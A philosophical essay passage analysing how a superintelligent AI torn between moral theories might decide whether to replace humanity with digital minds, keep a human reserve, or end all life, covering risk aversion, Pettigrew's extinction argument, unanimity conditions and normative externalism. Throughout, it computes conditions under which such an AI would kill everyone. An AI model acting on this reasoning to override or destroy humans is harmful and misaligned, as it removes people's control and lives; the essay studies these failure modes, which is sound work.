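The agent starts with the worst score and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r leaves probabilities as they are, this is ordinary expected value. If r squares them, the agent is cautious.

With r(p) = p², Reserve's value is

0.001 + 0.9² × 0.899 + 0.6² × 0.099 + 0.2² × 0.001 ≈ 0.765

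Refrain gets 0.319, Replace 0.160 and End life 0.010. Caution doesn't change the order, but it increases Reserve's lead over Refrain from about 0.32 to 0.45.

When no compromise option is available, this kind of caution barely changes the AI's choice. If the only options are Replace and Refrain, and the AI rescales the scores, it compares r(p) with r(1 − p), where p is its credence in the total welfare view. Since r always rises with probability, the AI chooses Replace whenever p is more than half, however cautious it is. If End life is also available, squaring the probabilities raises the credence at which the AI switches from Refrain to Replace only slightly, from about 48.1 percent to 48.6 percent.

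Caution can make swamping harder or easier. An AI without it prefers Replace to Reserve once the total welfare scores are multiplied by about 1,175. For a cautious AI that squares probabilities, the multiplier has to reach about 3,800. That higher figure assumes that the theories agree about how bad their worst options are, so the worst total welfare score is fixed at zero and multiplying doesn't change it. If the theories instead agree about how good their best options are, stretching the total welfare scale pushes its worst score, that of an empty universe, far below zero. The cautious AI then tries harder to avoid an empty universe, and a multiplier of about 1,100 is enough. In that case, caution makes the AI slightly more willing to kill everyone.

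### Should an agent be cautious about theories?

Orthodox decision theory leaves some room for caution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an outcome that is twice as choiceworthy needn't have twice the utility, so an agent can maximize expected utility and still be averse to risk in choiceworthiness. Baker's cap worked this way. Buchak's rule departs further from orthodoxy, and the usual motivation for it is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, which Mogensen describes using a lottery with 100 tickets:

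| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B is certain, and C to D, because both are long shots and C pays more. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences maximize expected utility, since tickets 1 to 89 pay the same on both options within each pair, and the two pairs differ only in what those tickets pay. Buchak's rule allows both preferences.

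It does so by violating the sure-thing principle, under which an event that makes no difference between two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. A theory that ranks two options equally could therefore determine which one a morally uncertain AI chooses, merely by scoring both high or both low. That is hard to defend when the theory ranks neither option higher. Buchak maintains that people who follow her rule are rational, and *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* defends this view against Rachael Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, who had both argued that only expected utility maximizers are rational.

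A separate difficulty arises for an agent that is cautious about theories but not about facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's expected gain. Because logarithms grow more slowly as gains increase, the rule is averse to moral risk. They test this with two equally likely theories and a coin flip. Act *a* scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act *b* scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way. Both acts have a 50 percent chance of scoring 2 and a 50 percent chance of scoring 1, but the rule ranks *a* higher. Its expected score is 1.5 on both theories, so its Nash product is 1.5, compared with about 1.41 for *b*.

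Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone should have this preference. Buchak's rule, applied to facts and theories together, is indifferent between *a* and *b*. That seems the better form of caution, because it depends on how badly things might go, not on whether the uncertainty is moral or factual.

The AI could also take its attitude to risk from moral theories, some of which favor caution about uncertain outcomes. In an early version of *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defend an "impartial" rule, which handles both moral and factual risk according to the agent's beliefs about which attitude to risk is correct. Ordinary expected choiceworthiness is always neutral about moral risk. Under the impartial rule, an AI that was sure the true theory favored caution would be cautious about moral error too. But if most of its credence were in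 a risk-neutral total welfare view, the rule would give humans little extra protection.

### When the AI doesn't know its own credences

All of this assumes that the AI has an exact credence in each theory, as Dietrich and Jabarian's model does. The AI might instead not know whether its credence in the total welfare view should be 20 or 60 percent. Economists call this ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture.

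An ambiguity-averse AI could calculate each option's expected score for every credence it considers reasonable, then choose the option whose lowest expected score is highest. If every possible set of credences seemed reasonable, this would amount to maximin. With a narrower range, the rule treats Replace and Refrain symmetrically. If the credence in the total welfare view lies between 20 and 60 percent, Replace might score as little as 0.2 and Refrain as little as 0.4, so humans survive. If it lies between 30 and 80 percent, the lowest scores are 0.3 and 0.2, and the AI kills everyone. The rule therefore favors human survival only when the midpoint of the range is below one half.

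### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Caution about outcomes could even favor human extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that total utilitarians who are at least moderately averse to risk should want humanity to end sooner, despite the happy people the future could contain.

In his model, a donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works toward a painless end to humanity. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and considers four possible futures. The last column of the table below gives the weight of each future under Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p^1.5, if the donor does nothing.

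| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. Without caution, donating to the Happy Future Fund is far better than doing nothing because it adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation, compared with about seven thousand from saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness.

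Caution reverses the ranking. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one gets nearly five times the weight, so making both less likely is an improvement and the Quiet End Foundation comes first. The donor doesn't have to be unusually timid to rank it first. Someone with this attitude would value a coin flip between seeing 100 new species of bird and seeing none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

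Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should choose the same way. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight roped together. The route ahead is dangerous, and she can't consult the others. Five would go on, but three are cautious enough to turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that someone who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will think the argument refutes the utilitarian premises, and he remains agnostic.

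### The replies

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a simpler explanation for people's intuition about the climber's decision, which is that it comes from a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

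They add that an act can change which attitudes to risk people have. A couple might have a child now who would grow up cautious, or a different child later who would grow up to love risk. Suppose having the child now is the bigger gamble. The cautious child's attitude then favors waiting and the bold child's favors not waiting, so whichever child the couple has, that child's attitude implies they should have had the other. A superintelligence would face an extreme version of this problem, because it could design its digital minds to enjoy risk and so make almost any gamble acceptable to those affected.

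Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's procedure doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk, because it applies caution to everyone's total welfare. Respecting individuals would mean working out how good the gamble is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then combining the results. Mogensen thinks this doesn't work for future people, because someone who would exist only in some outcomes has no expected welfare under the gamble as a whole.

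In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies with a case in which two cautious people, Asa and Bea, could either have 2 units of welfare each for certain or face a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble guarantees a total of 5 instead of 4, so a total utilitarian must choose it whatever their attitude to risk. Pettigrew accepts this result and thinks the utilitarian must justify their attitude to risk to Asa and Bea, but not necessarily the choice itself. Someone who cares about respecting Asa and Bea will think this shows them little respect. But even if Mogensen is right, his objection only removes the reason to adopt other people's caution. Pettigrew's argument would still apply to an AI that was cautious to begin with.

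The argument is weaker on its numbers, because it depends on estimating the chance of a miserable billion years more precisely than anyone can. In the forum discussion of *longtermism risk and extinction*, a commenter doubted that this chance was as high as one in ten million, and Pettigrew conceded that his result is "reasonably sensitive" to that figure. With r(p) = p^1.5, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead again if the probability is below about one in 24 million. For a more cautious donor, who squares probabilities, the threshold is about one in 100 million.

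The same commenter argued that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a one-in-ten-million risk when a wonderful future was far more likely. If the main case for Buchak's rule is that it fits ordinary caution, this result counts heavily against it. Pettigrew answered that expected utility theory also has strange implications for the distant future, such as that we should let a million people die to make a billion-year future very slightly more likely.

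Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make the most practical objection, that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a happy or mediocre one is better than turning it into an empty one. They recommend working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. They also expect that realistic attempts to end humanity would involve wars, pandemics or environmental ruin, which would make life worse for any survivors.

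A superintelligence that could end all life painlessly wouldn't risk botching the attempt, but it would also be much better than humans at preventing a miserable future by other means. It could keep a region for people and make sure nobody there built a torture chamber. Pettigrew's argument is a danger to humanity mainly if the AI thinks it can't reliably supervise the future or has no right to.

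### Which disaster does the AI fear most?

Pettigrew's donor has no moral doubts and is uncertain only about how the future will turn out. An AI in the same position might have to choose between Refrain and End life. Suppose it is certain of the total welfare view and believes that humans left alone will have either a very happy future or an equally miserable one. If it is neutral about risk, it spares humanity as long as the chance of misery is below 50 percent. If it is risk-averse and weights the happy future by the square of its probability, it ends all life once the chance of misery exceeds about 29 percent.

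Moral uncertainty gives the AI another disaster to avoid. Suppose it has 20 percent credence in the rights view, on which killing everyone is as bad as the miserable future is on the total welfare view, while leaving people alone is never wrong. The cautious AI now spares humanity until the chance of misery reaches about 43 percent. A neutral AI with the same beliefs would spare humanity until the chance reached 62.5 percent, so caution still makes the killing more likely. With 50 percent credence in the rights view, both would spare humanity unless misery was certain.

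Caution therefore protects humans when the worst outcome the AI considers possible is that it wrongly kills them. If it considers what might happen to them, or what they might do, to be worse, caution works against them. The example's table doesn't show this danger because it includes no miserable future. End life scores lowest on the total welfare view only because the other options all turn out well.

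### Waiting

Even a risk-neutral AI has a reason to avoid irreversible acts, since it may learn something that changes its mind. Take an AI with 90 percent credence in the total welfare view and 10 percent in the rights view, which must choose between Replace and Refrain. Each theory scores its preferred option 1 and the other 0, so replacing humanity now has an expected score of 0.9. If the AI could first find out for certain which theory was true, it would always make the right choice, though it might make it late. Let d be the fraction of the possible value that the delay destroys on the total welfare view. Waiting then scores

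1 − 0.9 × d

and is better than replacing humanity immediately as long as d is less than about 11 percent. The AI can replace humans later if that turns out to be right, but if it kills them now, it can't undo the wrong.

This argument works only if the AI could change its mind. If it expects to favor Replace whatever it learns, waiting only wastes time. Leaving humans alone must also keep the AI's options open, and it might not, because humans could build a rival AI or destroy themselves in the meantime. On the suffering-focused view, every day of delay contains suffering that nobody can undo, so waiting is partly irreversible too.

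Caution about theories can make the AI more patient. If it squares probabilities in the same example, it will accept a loss of up to about 19 percent from delay. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that caution can also make an agent unwilling to wait. In their case, humanity controls the fate of Earth and might later be able to reach another inhabited planet. There is a 70 percent chance that all civilizations become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 percent chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. An agent that squares probabilities rejects this gamble for either planet. It can end life on Earth now, or wait for a 50 percent chance of gaining the technology to end life on both.

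Ending life on Earth now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might let the agent stop a gamble it considers unacceptable. The new technology halves the chances of both the dystopia and the utopia. Under Buchak's rule, the best outcome loses proportionally more of its weight than the worst does, so the technology makes the prospect look worse. An AI that used this rule could hurry to act for this reason alone.

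Losses from delay are a more general threat. If the digital minds could flourish for a trillion years, a thousand-year delay would lose about one part in a billion, far less than the 11 percent loss that the risk-neutral AI would accept. But if the AI counts lives instead of fractions, it could accept almost no delay. As calculated earlier, it could give up at most 60 trillion future lives to spare humanity if each killing counts for ten thousand. If Häggström's figure of 10⁴⁵ lives for the Milky Way is spread evenly over a trillion years, a delay of about two trillionths of a second would lose 60 trillion lives. Even if the delay affected only our solar system, the AI could wait only about a fifth of a second.

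## Is there any protection on which all moral theories agree?

Every rule so far has depended on a contestable choice, such as how to count theories, how to compare their stakes or what happens if they reach no deal. The unanimity condition, also called the cross-theory Pareto condition, seems to avoid these choices. It requires the AI to prefer one option to another if every theory in which it has any credence ranks them that way. To apply it, the AI only needs to know how each theory ranks the two options. It doesn't need an exchange rate between theories, and it doesn't matter whether its credence in the total welfare view is 20 or 60 percent. By contrast, even a bargain that every theory ranks above disagreement depends on an assumption about what disagreement would lead to.

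The condition would protect humanity if, for every option that kills us, all the theories preferred the same alternative that doesn't. In the example, each of the four options is the sole favorite of one theory, so the theories never all prefer another option to it, and the AI may choose any of the four. Replace is permissible only because of the total welfare view. If the AI had no credence in that view, the other three theories would all prefer Reserve and the condition would forbid Replace, but a credence of even one in a trillion would permit it again.

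Every theory ranks the crueler way of replacing humanity below the painless one, so the unanimity condition rules out the crueler way. It still allows the AI to end humanity painlessly.

### Do ethical theories agree that extinction would be bad?

An author can invent an example in which moral theories disagree to any extent, so it helps to look at what philosophers have said about human extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that many assume it would be bad and ask how to avoid it. Others, including Finneron-Burns, ask whether it would be bad, and why.

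Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts their answers into three groups and applies them to a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week. The groups are based on the distinction between going extinct, which is an event or process, and being extinct, the condition that follows.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, saw nothing bad in people freely deciding to have no children, even if humanity ended as a result. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

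Further-loss views add that being extinct is bad because of everything that will then never happen. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 percent of humanity dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, count the happy people who would never live, perhaps 10⁵⁸ if most are digital. Hans Jonas thought that morality itself would vanish with us, and Samuel Scheffler thought that much of what we value, such as friendship and music, would disappear.

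Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans. They include David Benatar and the nineteenth-century pessimists Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann. Most oppose killing people to bring this about. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for instance, only asks people to stop having children. The Gaia Liberation Front, however, advocates wiping out humanity with engineered pathogens.

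| View | A superintelligence kills everyone | It persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Bad, often mainly because of the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Usually a terrible act, but with a better world afterward | Very good |

Nearly everyone agrees that killing us all would be bad, at least because of the suffering and early deaths. Torres calls this the consensus view. But a moral theory can count killing us as bad in one respect and still rank it as the best option overall, so this consensus does not amount to unanimity about which option is best.

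Suppose the AI could convert the rest of the universe, persuade people to have no more children, and leave the solar system alone until the last person died. On Häggström's figures, delaying the conversion of our solar system alone by a century would mean about 10²⁴ fewer happy lives. The total welfare view therefore implies that it would be better for the AI to kill 8 billion people painlessly today. So moral theories don't all agree even that the AI should let living people finish their lives.

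Some of the apparent agreement also comes from different uses of the word "humanity". Torres notes that Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. By these definitions, Replace might not count as human extinction. Torres therefore considers how further-loss views would judge an AI with no moral value of its own. The digital minds in the example, however, are happy and matter morally, so someone who regrets extinction only because of the lost happiness would have nothing to regret. Someone who agrees with Scheffler would still have a great deal to regret.

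### Would near-unanimity be enough?

Requiring strict unanimity among moral theories may not even rule out the crueler plan. An open-minded AI gives no theory zero credence, so it should have at least a tiny credence in one on which cruelty is good. That theory ranks the crueler plan above the gentle one, so the theories don't all agree.

The obvious remedy is a threshold rule, which could forbid the AI to choose an option whenever theories with a combined credence of at least, say, 90 percent prefer the same alternative. In the example, this rules out End life, because theories with exactly 90 percent credence prefer Reserve. It doesn't rule out Replace, because theories with only 60 percent credence prefer Reserve to it. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent would rule out Replace, but the rule would then be little more than a majority vote.

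A threshold can also require the AI to kill. If its credence in the total welfare view rose to 95 percent, a 90 percent threshold would require it to prefer Replace to Reserve even if Replace scored only a thousandth of a point higher on that view, however terrible the killing was on the rights view. Strict unanimity never requires this as long as the AI has any credence in the rights view.

Gustafsson also points out that ignoring theories with very little credence is a weaker form of My Favorite Option and can lead to the same circular preferences. Supermajority voting likewise leads to the same paradoxes as majority voting, only less often. A 90 percent threshold can produce a circle with ten equally likely theories and ten options. The first theory could rank the options from 1 to 10, the second from 2 to 10 and then 1, the third from 3 to 10 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Nine of the ten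 theories then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on, but nine also prefer 10 to 1, so the AI must rank every option below another.

### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Strict unanimity has much larger consequences if the AI applies it to gambles as well as to outcomes that are certain, even though it may look like a harmless minimum.

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if each person's ranking of gambles and society's ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Uncertain Values* (2021), Riedener proves a similar result with moral theories in place of people. The following axioms apply both to each theory's ranking and to the agent's overall ranking.

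- Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that both gambles otherwise lead to the same thing.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough risk of C is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B.

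Riedener's unanimity condition is slightly stronger than the one above. If two gambles are equally good on every theory, they must be equally good overall. If one gamble is at least as good as the other on every theory and better on at least one, it must be better overall.

It follows that the AI has to add. The axioms guarantee that each theory has a set of scores whose probability-weighted average measures how good a gamble is, and that the AI's overall ranking has such scores too. Because gambles that tie on every theory must tie overall, an option's overall value V can depend only on its scores u₁, u₂ and so on. Mixing two gambles mixes their scores in the same proportions, both within each theory and overall, so the relationship must be linear:

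V(A) = w₁ × u₁(A) + w₂ × u₂(A) + …

Each weight w is positive and combines the AI's credence in a theory with an exchange rate for that theory's units.

Any rule that doesn't work this way must violate one of the conditions. Nash bargaining, for example, violates independence. When the only options were Replace and Refrain, it ranked a lottery between them above both, but under the axioms a lottery between two options can't be better than both of them.

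My Favorite Theory violates unanimity, because it treats two options as equal whenever the leading theory does, even if one is better according to another theory. Letting the other theories break ties fixes this but violates continuity, as Riedener showed in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020). Suppose Replace and Reserve were exactly equal on the total welfare view, and the rights view broke the tie in favor of Reserve. The AI would rank Reserve above Replace, and Replace above End life. Continuity requires Reserve to stay above Replace if it carried a small enough risk of ending all life. But any such risk, even one in a trillion, would make Replace better on the total welfare view, so the AI would kill everyone for certain rather than accept that risk.

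The theorem doesn't determine the exchange rates. Gustafsson objects that many sets of weights satisfy the axioms and that choosing among them seems arbitrary. But whatever weights the AI chooses, the total welfare view can again outweigh the others if the value of happy minds has no upper limit. Continuity also rules out an absolute ban on killing, because a theory that satisfies the axiom can't treat one killing as infinitely bad. That ban was the strongest protection humans had when the AI added up uncapped scores.

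Riedener accepts that some theories violating the axioms deserve some credence, but restricts the theorem to theories that satisfy them. The theorem also covers only theories about how good outcomes are. A defender of an absolute right not to be killed can therefore say that the theorem doesn't apply to an AI that takes that right seriously.

Another response is to reject unanimity for gambles. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject a similar condition about people. Suppose Antonio and Leonore can either have 20 units of good each or face a coin flip that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The flip has an expected value of 20.5 for each, so it is better for both. But whichever way the coin lands, the result will be unequal, and an egalitarian who knew the result in advance would prefer 20 each. Riedener sees no comparable reason to want moral theories to do equally well.

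Caution seems a more promising reason to reject the condition. Suppose every theory the AI takes seriously is neutral about risk and scores one option at 20 for certain and another at 31 or 10, depending on a coin flip. The flip is better by every theory, since it averages 20.5. But an AI that applies Buchak's rule to uncertainty about facts and theories together, squaring the probability of the better outcome, values the flip at only 10 + 0.25 × 21 = 15.25 and takes the 20. Riedener finds this kind of caution very implausible, because even an agent certain of one theory could choose an option it knew to be worse by that theory's standards. Pettigrew's cautious donor does this if the true form of utilitarianism is neutral about risk. Defenders of caution can answer that attitudes to risk belong to the agent, not the theory, but they must then give up unanimity for gambles.

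### A plan that every theory rates as worse

Rules that avoid comparing stakes can also violate unanimity over a series of choices. Gustafsson shows this with an agent who expects to hear a new moral argument, and his numbers can be applied to three of the AI's options. Suppose the AI has credence only in the total welfare view and the rights view, and those three options now have the following scores. The two columns needn't use the same units.

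| | Total welfare view | Rights view |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 5 | 1 |
| Reserve | 4 | 4 |
| Refrain | 1 | 5 |

1. The AI starts with 50 percent credence in each theory. It knows that it will soon hear an argument supporting one of them, and thinks each is equally likely to get the support. Its credence in the supported theory will rise to 60 percent.
2. If the argument supports the total welfare view, the AI will have to choose between Replace and Reserve. Under My Favorite Theory, it will choose Replace.
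3. If the argument supports the rights view, the AI will have to choose between Refrain and Reserve, and it will choose Refrain.
4. Now consider this plan before the argument arrives, assuming that the total welfare view is true. Given the AI's credences, there is then a 60 percent chance that the argument will support that view. The plan's expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Planning to choose Reserve in either case would score 4.
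5. The numbers are symmetrical, so the rights view also gives the AI's plan 3.4 and the alternative 4.

The AI follows a plan that gives humans an even chance of death, although it knows that a plan to keep the reserve is available and is better on both theories. The same thing happens whenever the AI expects its credence to shift by less than 25 percentage points.

My Favorite Option, the Borda rule, and range and variance normalization all lead to the same plan if the AI applies them only to the options available to it. With two theories and two options, each of these rules follows the theory in which the AI has more credence. Gustafsson thinks this is hard to avoid, because an agent that can't compare stakes across theories knows only that they disagree and that one is slightly more likely, so it has no basis for doing anything else.

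The available options depend on which argument the AI hears, which may seem odd. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer case, in which a coin flip unrelated to the argument determines the choice. The result is the same. If the agent's credence again shifts by ten points, its plan scores 5.3 on each theory, while an available alternative scores 6. The AI's example also works for My Favorite Theory, My Favorite Option and the Borda rule if all three options are available whichever argument the AI hears. These rules still lead to Replace or Refrain, though range and variance normalization now lead to Reserve.

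The AI could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Neither theory would then recommend the bad plan, since each would recommend its own favorite in one case and Reserve in the other. But Gustafsson objects that the AI would have to ignore the new moral argument, and he sees no reason why the moment when it made the plan should have special authority. He raises a similar objection to broad normalization based on the agent's fundamental prior probabilities. He thinks it is implausible that what an agent should do now depends on what it believed before it had any evidence.

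Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the AI never changes its exchange rate. Gustafsson concludes that this might be the best approach even if the rate is partly arbitrary. (He also allows that rationality might require being certain of one moral theory, which would remove the problem without telling anyone which theory to believe.)

Humans wouldn't necessarily be safer. If one point on the total welfare view counts for more than two on the rights view, the AI will choose Replace if the argument supports the total welfare view, and Reserve otherwise. Humans still face an even chance of death under this plan. It doesn't violate unanimity, because it scores 4.6 on the total welfare view, which is better than always keeping the reserve.

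### When the weights depend on the option

A weighted sum respects unanimity only if the AI uses the same weights for every option. Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil consider robots whose weights vary, arguing in *Accounting for Context* that a machine should trust a theory less where circumstances make its verdicts unreliable. A robot with little computing power, for instance, can't predict distant consequences well, so it should give less weight to utilitarian verdicts that depend on them.

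In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. The robot has 60 percent credence in act utilitarianism, under which it should judge every act by its consequences, and 40 percent in a two-level version, under which it should follow rules where it has them and calculate consequences where it doesn't. Both theories favor the left room.

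For each room, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by the reliability of that theory's verdict on the room, then rescales the results to add up to one. The robot is bad at calculating consequences, so it sets reliability at 0.1 for every verdict except the two-level theory's verdict on the right room. That verdict gets a reliability of 1 because it comes from a simple rule about saving lives.

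| | Score, left | Adjusted credence, left | Score, right | Adjusted credence, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot enters the right room, though both theories prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that a decision rule combined with credences that depend on context will sometimes violate unanimity in this way if two conditions hold. First, whenever one theory scores option A higher than another theory scores option B, some credences for each option make the rule rank A above B. Second, the context can adjust the credences to any values. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness violates unanimity with either of the two adjustment methods they propose.

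Szabo and Modgil interpret the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university admitted men at a higher rate overall, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Similarly, the right room wins because its score comes mostly from the theory that gives both rooms high scores. They conclude that the violation isn't a problem and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

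The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores would leave that theory unchanged, yet the left room would then score higher, at about 8.2 to 3.9. The robot's decision depends on where each theory puts its zero, and that zero may be meaningless. It would be better to account for unreliable predictions in each theory's own expected scores and keep one credence per theory. If the robot can't predict whether the insulin will matter, both theories may stop preferring the left room, in which case they would have no unanimous preference for the robot to violate.

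An AI that adjusted its credences in this way could choose the crueler replacement. Suppose the gentle method is new and hard to predict, so the AI gives the total welfare view only a tenth of its usual weight when assessing that method. After rescaling so that its credences sum to 100 percent, its credence in that view falls from 40 percent to about 6 for the gentle method but stays at 40 for the crueler one. If the gentle method scores 1 on the total welfare view and 0 on the other theories, and the crueler one scores 0.9999 and −0.01, the crueler method has the higher expected score, at about 0.39 compared with 0.06.

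## Should an AI that can find the moral truth hedge at all?

Every decision rule for moral uncertainty assumes that an agent's moral doubts should affect what it does. Normative externalists deny this and hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral theory, regardless of what the agent believes about morality or how good its evidence is. If they are right, an AI with 40 percent credence in the total welfare view and 30 percent in the rights view doesn't need a rule for combining them, and it ought to leave humans alone if the rights view is true.

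*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two people who take a risk. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic. Martha prefers steak to tofu and, after reading the biology and the philosophy, is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible. Suppose both are right. Carla still shouldn't use the bottle. Weatherson thinks Martha may eat the steak, though he admits that this isn't intuitive. Someone who treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty would say she should order the tofu, which is certainly permissible.

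Weatherson thinks Martha may eat the steak because the view she acts on is true, regardless of her confidence in it. Under My Favorite Theory, she may eat it because she finds that view most likely. So on Weatherson's account, an AI that replaced humanity because the total welfare view was its leading theory would act wrongly if the rights view were true.

One of his arguments is about the coherence of the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle and knows what she believes. She thinks that eating steak might be wrong and is sure that eating tofu isn't, so she can deduce that eating steak is wrong for her. She then can't coherently keep believing that it is probably permissible. The principle would force anyone who accepts it to be certain about every question of this kind, which is absurd.

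The usual solution is to distinguish two senses of "ought". MacAskill and colleagues use the example of a doctor who can split a drug between a human and a chimpanzee. She ought to split it in one sense but not in the other. Concluding that she ought to split it gives her no reason to change her credences in the two moral theories.

MacAskill and Ord think there must be a second sense of this kind. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but she isn't sure. She would lose nothing by choosing the risotto, so ordering the foie gras seems like a mistake, even if animals don't matter. They add that "do what is right" is useless advice to someone who can't tell what is right.

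MacAskill and colleagues also imagine that the doctor could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will think about chimpanzees after long reflection. Surely she should buy it. But under either theory, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than doing the right thing immediately, so neither gives her a reason to buy it. An AI deciding whether to replace humanity would be in the same position. If the total welfare view is true, every hour it spends on ethics delays the bliss, and if the rights view is true, it could have left humans alone straight away. It therefore has a reason to think first only if it takes its own doubts into account.

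### Does a false moral belief excuse?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues against hedging from what it implies about blame.

1. If what people should do depends on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral theory should do what that theory requires.
2. People who do what they should, given their beliefs, are not to blame. Anne, for example, gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure. It is poison, but she is blameless.
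3. Someone who acts on a false moral theory, while certain of it, would therefore be blameless too.
4. But Max, who works for a Mafia family, sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. He is clearly to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people.

Weatherson gives a less violent pair of cases. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, but it has received bad supplies and the spouse falls ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's because of his sincere and widely shared views about women. When they learn of their mistakes, Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse, but Hannibal should feel ashamed.

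Harman concludes that moral credences make no difference to what someone should do unless they provide evidence about something else. If an adviser with sound moral views warns Betsy that pressing a button has a 10 percent chance of being gravely wrong, she shouldn't press it, because it may well hurt someone. An AI should likewise take such a warning from a trustworthy human seriously. But the AI in the example already knows what each of its options would do, so Harman would say its moral credences are irrelevant.

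Hedging can also wrong people. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her brother. He now gives 10 percent credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, a hedging rule requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks that Sue could rightly resent this, even if she knew his reasons. Humans would have a much stronger complaint if the rights view were true and a hedging AI killed them because the stakes were higher on the total welfare view.

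MacAskill and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier work by Bykvist, agree that certainty alone is no excuse, since someone who was sure that genocide was right would still be to blame. But they think the doctor, who has considered all the evidence she could get, deserves praise for avoiding the risk of a grave wrong. They also judge how well an agent's choices fit its moral beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are true, so the doctor can choose well given her beliefs even if they are false.

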